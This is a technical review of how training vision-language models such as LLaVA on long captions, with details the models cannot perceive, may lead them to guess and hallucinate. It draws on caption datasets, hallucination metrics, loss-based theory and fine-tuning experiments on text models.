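# Training vision-language models on descriptions richer than they can perceive

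## How vision-language models learn to describe images, and what the argument claims

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images and answers in text. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about charts and describe surroundings to people who cannot see. They learn to describe images mostly by imitation. During training, the model receives an image and a description written by a person or a stronger model, and an optimiser adjusts the model until it gives that description a high probability. Over the past few years, these descriptions have grown from one sentence to a long paragraph. A small model often cannot make out everything the paragraph mentions, but training still rewards it for reproducing the whole description. Several research groups suspect that this teaches models to hallucinate, or make statements about an image that the image does not support.

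### From image to text

Most direct tests of that suspicion use LLaVA or a closely related model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with three parts. The vision encoder g turns an image X into Z = g(X), a set of vectors (lists of numbers) that stand for patches of the picture. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. A connector converts each vector into the format in which the language model receives words. In the first LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix W, so the language model received H = W·Z. The language model, an open chat model called Vicuna, takes in H and the user's request and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The connector and language model have no access to image details that the encoder leaves out of Z.

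Training uses the ordinary objective of language models. For a reference answer with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model assigns the probability

p(answer | image, request) = p(x₁ | image, request) × p(x₂ | image, request, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | image, request, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

and training raises this product. Each token contributes one factor. Nothing in the formula marks which tokens the image vectors support, so the name on a distant shop sign enters on the same terms as the street it stands in.

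The training runs in two stages. In the first, feature alignment, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, on 595,000 web images with their original captions. In the second, visual instruction tuning, they trained W and the language model together on about 158,000 requests and answers about images. LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen throughout, so richer captions could not improve it. At most, they could teach the rest of the model to get more out of the vectors it already received. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to the second stage rather than to the architecture. Researchers still use the recipe. *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) treats it as standard, and *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) includes LLaVA's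 2023 successor, LLaVA-1.5, among its test models.

The first LLaVA took images at 224 by 224 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) took 336 by 336, the most that any available version of CLIP accepted. It also replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. At 336 by 336, the encoder produces 576 vectors per image (*X-LLaVA*, 2024), one for each patch in a 24 by 24 grid, where each patch is 14 pixels wide.

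How much detail is lost depends on the photograph. *DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024) pairs long descriptions with about 15,000 photographs, typically 2048 by 1536 pixels. Fitting one into a 336-pixel square shrinks it about sixfold along each side, so each patch covers about 85 pixels of the original's width. Lettering 40 pixels tall shrinks to between six and seven pixels, or to just over four in a 224-pixel square. Small print and the exact number of distant objects are lost first, and long captions often mention both. By a rough automatic count, 54.6% of DOCCI descriptions state how many of something there are and 23.3% report written text. Liu and colleagues encountered this limit when they asked the first LLaVA for the brand of a yogurt in a photograph of a full fridge, and noted that the question requires high-resolution input as well as broad knowledge.

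One way to increase resolution is to cut the image into tiles and encode each one separately, as in the LLaVA-1.5 paper, for up to 672 by 448 pixels in total. But *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) points out that small models also fail at visual tasks for reasons other than resolution. Higher resolution therefore narrows the gap between what a caption describes and what the model can perceive, but may not close it.

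### Where the long descriptions come from

The cheapest long descriptions come from language models that never receive the image. A text-only GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 examples in LLaVA-Instruct, LLaVA's training set, from short captions and object boxes in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Models that accept images, such as GPT-4V or Gemini, can work from the picture itself. Gemini wrote the captions in PixelProse, the dataset described in *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), and Yanuka and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write new captions for the DOCCI photographs. In each case, the model that writes the text is the teacher and the model trained on it is the student.

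Paid annotators write the longest descriptions. For DOCCI, they first listed the objects in a photograph with their attributes, then merged the list into one text, then enriched it. The photographer had deliberately taken groups of near-identical pictures, and the descriptions had to tell them apart, which pushes writers towards small details. Given a description and five similar photographs, people picked the right one 97.1% of the time. For *ImageInWords*, Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024) had several crowd workers in turn correct and extend a Google vision-language model's drafts for each image. For PixMo-Cap, introduced in *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), annotators talked about each image for at least 60 seconds, later 90, and software transcribed them. The training mix of *Molmo2* (2026) still includes about 710,000 PixMo-Cap captions.

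| Descriptions | Writer | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | people | about 11 words |
| DOCCI photographs, new captions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 words |
| PixelProse | Gemini | 106 words |
| DOCCI | people | 136 words by its makers' count, 122 by that of Yanuka and colleagues |
| PixMo-Cap | people, speaking | 196 words |
| ImageInWords | people correcting drafts | 217 tokens |

### False details and unseen details

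One DOCCI caption describes a monorail in Las Vegas, with three limousines parked under the track and, in the background, a hotel with "SAHARA" in large letters down its side. Both details are correct. If the annotator had written four limousines, the caption would contain a false detail, one that is not in the image. Yanuka and colleagues argue that a small model whose earlier training used low-resolution images may still be unable to read the sign, and their method also flags the limousines as more than the model can reliably report. For that model, the sign and the limousines are unseen details, which are in the image but which the model cannot make out.

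Whether a detail is unseen depends on the model and is a matter of degree. In the paper's worked example, the model gives ten answers when asked how many limousines there are, and four of them are "three". The model could be seeing the limousines poorly, or it could be making a sensible guess, since three is a likely number of parked cars. Similarly, a model that has recognized "Las Vegas" and "monorail" might guess "Sahara" for the sign without reading any of its letters.

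False details and unseen details need different remedies. Anyone with good eyesight and enough time can find false details and delete them. Unseen details pass that check because they are accurate. Garg and colleagues told their annotators to include only what they could deduce from visual cues. That rule guards against false details but not unseen ones, because it allows anything the annotator can see, even if the model can't.

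Researchers have disagreed about whether the early training sets describe objects that aren't in the images or real objects that are hard to see. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) wrote that the synthetic data behind LLaVA and similar models describe nonexistent objects and activities. In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 invented no objects when it described COCO images. It faithfully included the objects on COCO's own lists, some so small or well hidden that human observers struggled to find them. If they are right, some of the data that looks bad is accurate, but the student model cannot check it against its input.

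### The narrow and the broad claim

The LLaVA-1.5 paper contains an early version of the argument. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA hallucinated considerably less when they raised the input to resolutions such as 448 by 448 pixels. Many people blamed the hallucinations on errors in the training descriptions, but Liu and colleagues inferred from this result that a model may tolerate a few such errors. They argue that the model "*learns* to hallucinate" when a large enough amount of the training data describes details too fine for it to discern in the input.

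Zhai and colleagues proposed that training ties the word for an object to the image if the encoder picks up the object, and to other words if it doesn't. In the second case, they suggested, the model later guesses from those other words. Yanuka and colleagues proposed much the same hypothesis about captions that are too complex for the student.

The narrow form of the argument is that training a model on details it cannot see makes it guess at details of that kind. A model trained on thousands of captions like the one about the monorail would give numbers for distant cars and names for blurred signs, and its guesses would tend towards whatever usually appears in such scenes. It would still describe the monorail itself as well as before. Cutting the unseen details from the captions should therefore mainly remove errors about small, distant or illegible things.

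The broad form adds that such training makes a model rely less on the image even for things it can see. If so, the model should also make errors about clearly visible things, such as the colour of the monorail. Swapping the photograph should also change the model's description less after the training than before. If only the narrow claim is true, a user who knows roughly how sharp the model's input is can discount the fine detail and trust the rest. The broad claim is much more serious because it means that training on long captions can damage abilities the model already had.

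A rise in a model's overall hallucination rate is compatible with either claim. To tell the claims apart, researchers have to sort the errors by whether the model could have seen what it got wrong.

### Counting hallucinations

CHAIR, a measure from 2018, compares the objects a caption mentions with the objects annotators marked in the image. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. CHAIR-S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, though some papers count sentences instead. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of marked objects that the caption mentions.

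Suppose two models describe a street photograph with ten marked objects. Model A writes four sentences that name eight objects. Six of them are in the photograph, and the two that are not appear in the same sentence. Its CHAIR-I is 2/8, or 25%, and its coverage is 6/10, or 60%. Its CHAIR-S is 100% if the unit is the caption and 25% if it is the sentence. Model B writes only "a car on a street". Both objects are in the photograph, so its CHAIR-I and CHAIR-S are zero, and its coverage is 20%. Judged by CHAIR alone, B is perfect, although A correctly names three times as many objects.

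Published comparisons have had this problem. In Zhai and colleagues' CHAIR test, InstructBLIP, a contemporary of LLaVA, had a CHAIR-I of 1.7%, against 18.4% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. But InstructBLIP's captions averaged 2.3 words and LLaVA's about 90. When the same researchers prompted both models for around 100 words, the figures were 22.3% and 23.8%, so InstructBLIP's lead fell from 16.7 percentage points to 1.5. The second test also used different images and had GPT-4 do the checking, so length may not explain the whole change.

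POPE avoids the problem of length by asking yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. It chooses the objects in three ways: at random, from those frequent in the dataset, and from those that often occur with what is in the image. A model that always answers yes gets about half the questions right. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA came close to that on the co-occurring objects, answering yes to 87% of the questions and getting 57% right. AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, scores both free descriptions and yes-or-no answers, which is useful because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Of four models, Shikra, which has LLaVA's structure, had the best accuracy on POPE's frequent and co-occurring objects but the worst hallucination rates when Zhai and colleagues asked for long captions.

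A single change in the training data can improve one measure and worsen another. Zhai and colleagues trained the small LLaVA on SVIT, a set of 2.4 million examples written by GPT-4, instead of LLaVA-Instruct. Its captions grew from 110 to 297 words, and its coverage rose from 33.6% to 47.5%. CHAIR-S worsened from 82% to 87%, while CHAIR-I improved slightly, from 25.3% to 23.3% (the paper's table swaps these two column headings, as its other tables show). The model answered yes to 97% of POPE's questions about random objects. The researchers concluded that more instruction data increases hallucination. That holds for CHAIR-S and POPE, but a 297-word caption has far more room for at least one mistake, and the longer captions were no less accurate per object mentioned.

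CHAIR and POPE are also weak tests for the argument about unseen details because they only measure whether objects exist. A model that described the three limousines as five, or misread the name of the hotel, would not score lower on either.

A hallucination rate is much easier to interpret when coverage and caption length are reported with it. Zhai and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA at input resolutions of 112, 224 and 336 pixels. As resolution increased, CHAIR-S fell from 79% to 74% to 64% and CHAIR-I from 21.7% to 19.3% to 16.0%. Coverage rose slightly, from 32.0% to 33.4%, and the captions stayed at around 110 words, so the model did not become more accurate by saying less. The test set had only 100 images, but a drop of 15 points is hard to attribute to chance alone. The argument predicts this drop, but it would also be expected if training captions did no harm, because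 a model with higher-resolution input can perceive more detail at test time, whatever it learned before. Separating the two explanations requires models that perceive equally well but were trained on different captions.

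## What imitation training does with a detail the model cannot see

The argument against over-detailed captions starts from the cross-entropy loss that training lowers. This loss is the average of −log p over the words of the reference captions, where p is the probability the model gives to each word. We can work out from it what a well-trained model does when it reaches the word for something its image vectors do not show.

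### Why the best fit is a frequency

Take one position in a caption, where the model has the image vectors z and the text so far, t. Among training captions with the same z and t, let f(w) be the share that continue with the word w, and let p(w) be the probability the model gives to w. The average loss at that position is

−Σ f(w) log p(w) = −Σ f(w) log f(w) + Σ f(w) log [f(w) / p(w)]

where the sums run over all words. The first term on the right is the entropy of f, and no change to the model alters it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and reaches zero only when p(w) equals f(w) for every word. The model with the lowest loss is therefore the one that reproduces the frequencies exactly.

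The annotator wrote with the photograph X in view, whereas the model has only z. Different photographs can produce the same z, and f averages over all of them:

f(w | z, t) = Σ P(X | z, t) · f(w | X, t)

When the vectors identify an object, nearly all the photographs in this sum contain it, and f puts almost all its weight on one word. If the vectors contain no information about the object, f is how often each word appears in captions of similar scenes.

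*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an AI Alignment Forum post from the days of GPT-3, contains a sum of the same form. (Behavior cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations.) The post points out that drawing a word from such an average is equivalent to guessing the hidden fact first and then writing as if one had observed it. The demonstrator did observe it, so the demonstrations contain no hesitation for the model to copy.

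### A mouse, a cup or a phone

Here is an invented example. Each of 100 training images shows a laptop with a small object beside it, and the encoder turns the object into the same blur every time. Nothing else in the pictures gives it away. The captions, all of them correct, name a mouse in 60 images, a cup in 25 and a phone in 15. After "a laptop and a", the best fit is 60% "mouse", 25% "cup" and 15% "phone", and the loss at that word is

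−(0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.15 ln 0.15) ≈ 0.94 nats

The loss here is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A model that could see the objects could bring the loss to zero. A model that can't see them does best by matching its probabilities to how often each object appears in the captions. Putting 98% on "mouse" and 1% on each of the others instead gives a loss of about 1.85 nats. Starting from the matching probabilities and moving a fifth of the total to "something", which would be true of all 100 images, raises the loss to 1.16 nats, because no caption contains that word. The same applies to ending the sentence at the laptop. Because the training captions never leave the object out or express doubt about it, training drives the probability of doing either towards zero.

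The model's output depends on how the software picks words from these probabilities. If it always picks the most likely word, the model writes "mouse" for all 100 images and is wrong in 40. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, the chance of a correct word is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 44.5%, so the model is wrong 55.5% of the time. Leaving the small object out of the training captions removes both these errors and the correct mentions. The table assumes that annotators marked only the laptop and the small object in each image.

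| Training captions and choice of words | Wrong mentions per 100 images | Correct mentions of the small object | CHAIR-I | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object named, likeliest word | 40 | 60 | 20% | 80% |
| Object named, random draw | 55.5 | 44.5 | 27.8% | 72.3% |
| Object left out | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

All 100 captions match their photographs, so checking them would lead to no corrections, and a model retrained on them would make the same 40 errors. The 60 correct mentions are also guesses, because the model would have written "mouse" whatever lay beside the laptop. Measures that count only wrong objects count these guesses as correct.

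A guess also affects the text that follows it. Suppose 45 of the 60 mouse captions go on to call the mouse black. Once the model has written "mouse", it fits those captions best by giving "black" a 75% probability as the colour, even if the photograph shows a cup. And if a caption contains five unrelated details as hard to see as the object beside the laptop, and the best guess for each is right 60% of the time, all five are right in only about 8% of captions.

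### Schulman's version for text models

The argument was already familiar from text-only models. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made it in a 2023 talk, "RL and Truthfulness", summarised by the news site The Decoder. He described a pretrained language model as holding something like a graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to turn into answers. If a training example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi", and the model already has that fact, it learns to output facts it has. If another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*, and the model has never encountered the film, it learns to answer without having the fact, even though this answer is also correct.

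Schulman expected the same problem when one model generates another's training data. His example was Alpaca, an early open model fine-tuned on the output of a larger OpenAI model. He predicted that a smaller model with fewer facts would learn from such data to follow instructions, but also to hallucinate more. He proposed including examples that express doubt or challenge a premise, then using reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, to teach it when to respond that way.

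Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained the argument more fully and made one of its assumptions explicit. A model trained on an answer it does not know may just memorise that question and answer, which does little harm or good. The training does damage if the model generalises, because the model then learns to make up answers.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that the argument seems to assume fine-tuning does not change the facts a model has stored. If training updates all the weights, the model can learn that the film is called *Solo*. For the second, a reader cited a figure in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. In that figure, models fine-tuned on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the base models and the versions given further reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that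 the figure pools model sizes, and that the advantage over reinforcement learning appears only in the largest model. Later experiments on text models isolated the effect of unknown facts, which this comparison does not do.

The first objection is weaker for images. LLaVA's second training stage updates the whole language model, so the model could memorize that the hotel in one photograph is the Sahara, but that won't help it read the sign in the next. Unlike a film's name, the object beside a laptop changes from picture to picture, so the only lasting fact to learn is how often each object appears there.

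Goldberg applied the argument only to questions that a model must answer from what it learned in training. He considered supervised training very effective for tasks grounded in a supplied text, such as summaries. Describing a detail that the student cannot see is the first kind of task, even though the detail is in the image. The teacher can see it, but the vectors the student receives do not contain it, so the student has to produce the word from what it has learned about desks.

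### What the theorems prove

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned a related idea into a theorem. They considered arbitrary facts, the kind that no rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. A model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often, on average, in the language it was meant to learn. With high probability over training sets, they showed,

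hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The share seen once gives an estimate, known as the Good–Turing estimate, of how much of the world the training data missed. If half the lunches in a sample appear only once, about half of the next lunches will be new. A calibrated model must give new lunches roughly that much probability. It cannot tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so most of the new lunches it produces are false.

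The theorem assumes error-free training data with at most one such fact per document. It also assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that no unseen fact is much likelier than the rest. The assumption that matters most for captioning is that the model generates text without a prompt. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up, defines a fact in this framework as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By that standard "a laptop and a mouse" is a fact, because captions in the training set contain it, even when the photograph shows a cup. The theorem therefore supports the argument about captions only by analogy. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical reason for hallucination when the model has a source document to work from, since one can check its output against the source and discard the mistakes. This requires a checker that can read the source,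 and one that uses the same blurred vectors as the model cannot tell a mouse from a cup.

The later paper comes closer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". They compared generating a valid answer with the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid, and showed that the error rate in generation is at least roughly twice the error rate in judging. One cause of error on their list is a "poor model", which cannot represent the distinction it needs. For questions with exactly one correct answer and no way to abstain, they proved that

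error rate ≥ 2 (1 − 1/C) × opt

where C is the smallest number of answers on offer to any question and opt is the lowest error rate in judging that any model of the given type can reach. This bound has no calibration term, so it holds however the model was trained.

Their example is a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". The deciding word is outside its window, so the best possible judge is right half the time, opt is 1/2, and the model errs in at least half of its answers. A captioner has the same problem if its encoder gives identical vectors for a photograph of a mouse and one of a cup. It must assign "mouse" the same probability for both, so raising that probability makes an error less likely on the mouse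 photograph and equally more likely on the cup photograph. In the example with 100 images, where the objects are not equally common, the minimum error rate is 40% for any model that has to name one of the three.

The bound carries over only if the photograph counts as the prompt and the encoder counts as part of the poor model. If the prompt is instead the vectors that the language model receives, the photograph becomes what Kalai and colleagues call hidden context, which their analysis leaves out. The first reading is more natural for a captioning system, because users judge the caption against the picture.

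Kalai and colleagues also argue that cross-entropy training pushes models towards calibration. This is compatible with the forum post's claim that behavior cloning is miscalibrated, because the first claim is about the model's probabilities and the second is about the text it writes. In the laptop example, the model gives "mouse" a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time, so its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But the sentence it writes, "a laptop and a mouse", is as unqualified as the annotator's, so the doubt is visible only to software that reads the probabilities.

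Later training could bring it into the text, but Kalai and colleagues think that common grading methods discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With t at 0.9, an error loses nine points, and the guess "mouse" scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, compared with zero for not answering.

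### From the narrow claim to the broad one

The derivation yields the narrow claim about unseen details but not the broad one, because at the lowest loss the model uses any information the vectors carry, however faint.

In a slightly different version of the example, the blur is a little taller in 20 of the 25 cup images, 6 of the 60 mouse images and 1 of the 15 phone images. Among the 27 images with a taller blur, "cup" is the best guess and is right 20 times. Among the other 73, "mouse" is right 54 times. The captions are the same as before, but a model that learns to use the hint makes 26 errors instead of 40, so in this case training on a barely visible object makes the model rely on the image more.

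The broad claim also requires the model to learn a habit of taking words from the surrounding text instead of from the image. This is possible because a real network uses the same weights for every word and never quite reaches the best fit. If the text predicts a large share of caption words about as well as the vectors do, the optimiser may strengthen the use of text generally, and the model may then follow the text even where the image would predict the word better. Zhai and colleagues describe a mechanism of this sort when they suggest that some object words become tied to other words. But cross-entropy does not force the habit to spread to clearly visible objects. Whether it spreads depends on the network, the length of training and the mix of captions, and only experiments can settle the question. Schulman's argument doesn't establish the habit either, since it concerns invented answers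 where knowledge is missing. Where the model has the knowledge, Goldberg expected supervised training to push it in the right direction.

### When training can teach the model to see

Even the narrow claim assumes that the detail stays unseen throughout training. In the example, the model's loss is 0.94 nats higher because it cannot see the object, and learning to see it would remove that extra loss. If the encoder is trained too, it can learn to distinguish mice from cups, because captions that name them provide the necessary training signal. This cannot happen in LLaVA, whose encoder is frozen, but it can in models that train the encoder.

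The assumption can fail with a frozen encoder too, when the vectors contain the information but the rest of the model has not learned to use it. Kalai and colleagues' category of poor models includes both a type of model that cannot represent a distinction and one that could but fits badly. More training on detailed captions may fix the second problem, but it won't fix the first, even if the vectors contain the information. The forum post makes the same point with mental arithmetic, where an imitator that has all the numbers but calculates worse than its demonstrator learns to bluff, just as it would if the numbers were missing. Unseen details are therefore hard to identify in advance, because questioning a model before fine-tuning shows only what it cannot make out yet, which may include details that fine-tuning would teach it to see.

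The derivation also assumes that the model has learned only general frequencies. A large network that goes over the same images many times can memorise which caption belongs to which picture, and its training loss then falls below the 0.94 floor without any gain on new pictures. The derivation also assumes that these frequencies are the same in training and in use. A model that learned them from office desks will write "mouse" too often in a kitchen.

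Finally, every caption in the example names the small object, but real annotators skip some things, and imitation copies how often they do so. If they tend to leave out small or blurred details, the student can learn to leave them out too, and it then guesses less than the example suggests. According to the forum post, an imitator that knows more than its demonstrator also learns to discard the extra knowledge, so captions that are too short would train a model to omit objects it sees clearly.

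## Experiments on language models trained on facts they did not know

Theory alone cannot show whether training a model on details it cannot perceive also makes it worse at handling the details it can. Researchers have run the equivalent experiment on text-only models, which are easier to control because researchers can test which facts a model knows before fine-tuning and then choose how many unknown facts to include in the training set.

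### Grading facts before training

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work follows. They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google language model from 2023, without instruction training. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions made from database entries, such as where a person was born or who founded a company.

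They put each question to the model ten times, each time after a different set of four solved examples. Each time, they recorded the model's likeliest answer and another 16 answers drawn at random, in which likelier answers came up more often. This gave four grades:

- HighlyKnown: the likeliest answer was right all ten times (24% of the facts).
- MaybeKnown: it was right some of the time (23%).
- WeaklyKnown: it was never right, but at least one random draw was (17%).
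- Unknown: all 170 answers were wrong (36%).

One Unknown question was where Benedict is. The model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County.

Every training set had 6,142 questions, and the researchers varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all. No name or answer appeared in both the training and test questions, so the model could not learn test answers during training. Differences in test accuracy therefore came mostly from questions the base model could already answer. Training ran for 50 passes over the data, by which point the model got every training question right. The researchers also recorded its accuracy when it did best on a separate set of questions, which was after 5 to 10 passes.

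### What the unknown facts did

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its accuracy was highest, it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, removing them raised accuracy substantially, and the gain was larger when they made up more of the set. Models trained only on the known facts lost very little accuracy over the same 50 passes, so the length of training alone did not cause the drop.

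Gekhman and colleagues fitted an equation to the results after every pass:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown training facts that the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. The equation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. It predicts 44.2% accuracy for a model that has learned every fact in a training set of only known facts, and 28.6% if the facts are all Unknown. Hallucination thus rises linearly with the number of Unknown facts the model has learned. Unknown facts it has not yet learned do not reduce accuracy, which explains why stopping training early avoids most of the harm.

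The researchers also trained models on one grade at a time. The table gives test accuracy at the best point and, after the arrow, at 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% | 0.6% → 0.7% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% | 1.0% → 1.3% |
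| Unknown only | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% | 0.6% → 3.2% |

The model that learned only Unknown facts failed 44% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. For a captioner, this would be like getting the colour of the monorail wrong, as well as the name on the distant hotel. So text models do suffer the kind of damage the broad claim predicts, at least after long training. The damage also extended to seven question types that were absent from training, where the coefficient of U was −3.0, so learning the locations of places made the model somewhat worse at naming the founders of companies.

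Training on MaybeKnown facts gave higher overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones, mainly because the model did ten points better on MaybeKnown test questions. If the same is true of captions, limiting them to what the student sees with complete certainty would be too cautious.

### Wrong answers copy the training answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions a model cannot answer. They reasoned that a model has trouble learning the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still lower its loss by learning which answers usually go with such questions. They called this a "blind guess" and predicted that the model would fall back on it for new unfamiliar questions. The model matches frequencies, as in the laptop example, but here its guess ignores the question.

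One experiment tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, with multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. One copy of the model was trained on a set in which the answers A, B, C and D were equally common. A second copy was trained on a set in which the four answers were equally common for familiar questions, but the answer to an unfamiliar question was always B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over all four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

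Kang and colleagues compared three sets of labels on trivia questions from TriviaQA. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave wrong answers more often as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with the label "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, gave that reply more often as the questions became less familiar. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and it gave the reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions, so these labels help only if they are attached to questions the model cannot answer.

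Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a training set with equal numbers of known and Unknown facts. With the original labels, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% after 50 passes. When the Unknown half was relabelled "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at its best point and got 61.8% of those right. This accuracy did not fall with further training. As a share of all test questions, relabelling cut wrong answers from 57% to 22%, but also cut right answers from 43% to 36%.

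Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when Kang and colleagues gave it 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. It abstained when they removed the penalty for abstaining. Under the second rule, a guess has a higher expected score than abstaining only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right, so "mouse" in the laptop example would have the same expected score as abstaining.

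Long answers are harder to relabel because they mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues noted that each one would need a new version that omits only the unfamiliar facts, which takes a lot of work to write. They instead used reinforcement learning with a second model that scored texts by estimating how many of their facts were right and wrong. The share of true facts rose from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. When the scoring model had learned from another model's texts, the shares rose only to 53% and 54%, because it gave high scores to claims it could not check.

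### Did the model learn to guess, or did it forget?

Gekhman and colleagues counted any lost answer as a hallucination, whether the model had forgotten the fact or still stored it and answered something else. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If training on unknown facts teaches a general habit of answering without knowledge, unknown facts on any subject should do harm, and a reminder of how to use known facts might undo much of it. If learning new facts overwrites old ones, the model should mostly lose facts that it stores in a similar way to the new ones. Protecting the old facts during training should then prevent the losses, even if training still rewards answers the model did not know.

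Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that forgetting causes these hallucinations. They first reproduced the earlier result on newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 93% accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts, then fell to 78% as it learned the Unknown ones. When trained without the Unknown facts, it finished at 96%.

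They then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented names, accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak. With identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. In sets of 10,000 facts, the researchers also replaced one or two parts of each name with random characters. Accuracy fell less when the names were less like real ones, by 10.3 points for full names, 7.2 with one part replaced, 3.8 with two and 2.1 for identifiers.

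A simplified model of memory accounts for this order. Suppose the network stores each place as an internal vector k, and each possible answer as an output vector u. One training step on a new place j with answer a then changes the score of any answer y for an old place h by

Δs = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the last factor is large. For an identifier the last factor is much smaller, so Milan is nearly safe.

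Two remedies are consistent with this explanation. In the first, Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between words, and froze the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store many of their facts. The model still learned to answer questions, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. Its accuracy on the old ones stayed at 93%. The second remedy, self-distillation, penalizes the model when its output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy. The model then learned almost as many new facts as in ordinary training, but its accuracy on the old ones fell only about 2 points from its peak, instead of 15.

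Training on everyday instruction data did less harm. With ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below its starting level. Self-distillation limited the fall from the peak to 1.7 points.

The identifier experiment is strong evidence against a habit of guessing that spreads to every question. It does not rule out a more selective habit, because a model can distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a city name and could learn to guess only for identifiers. The experiment also measured harm only on facts the model had known beforehand, not on questions it could never answer, where blind guessing would occur. A model could both guess when it lacks knowledge and lose knowledge it had through interference.

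Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found signs that some of the lost knowledge is still in the model. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and first taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of these known people, but for one kind of fact, such as the university, they used people the model had not seen. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half for the remaining known people, and accuracy on other kinds fell less. Even a few new facts reduced accuracy severely if they were the only training examples of their kind, but when known examples of the same kind were mixed in, the drop stayed mild until the new facts dominated.

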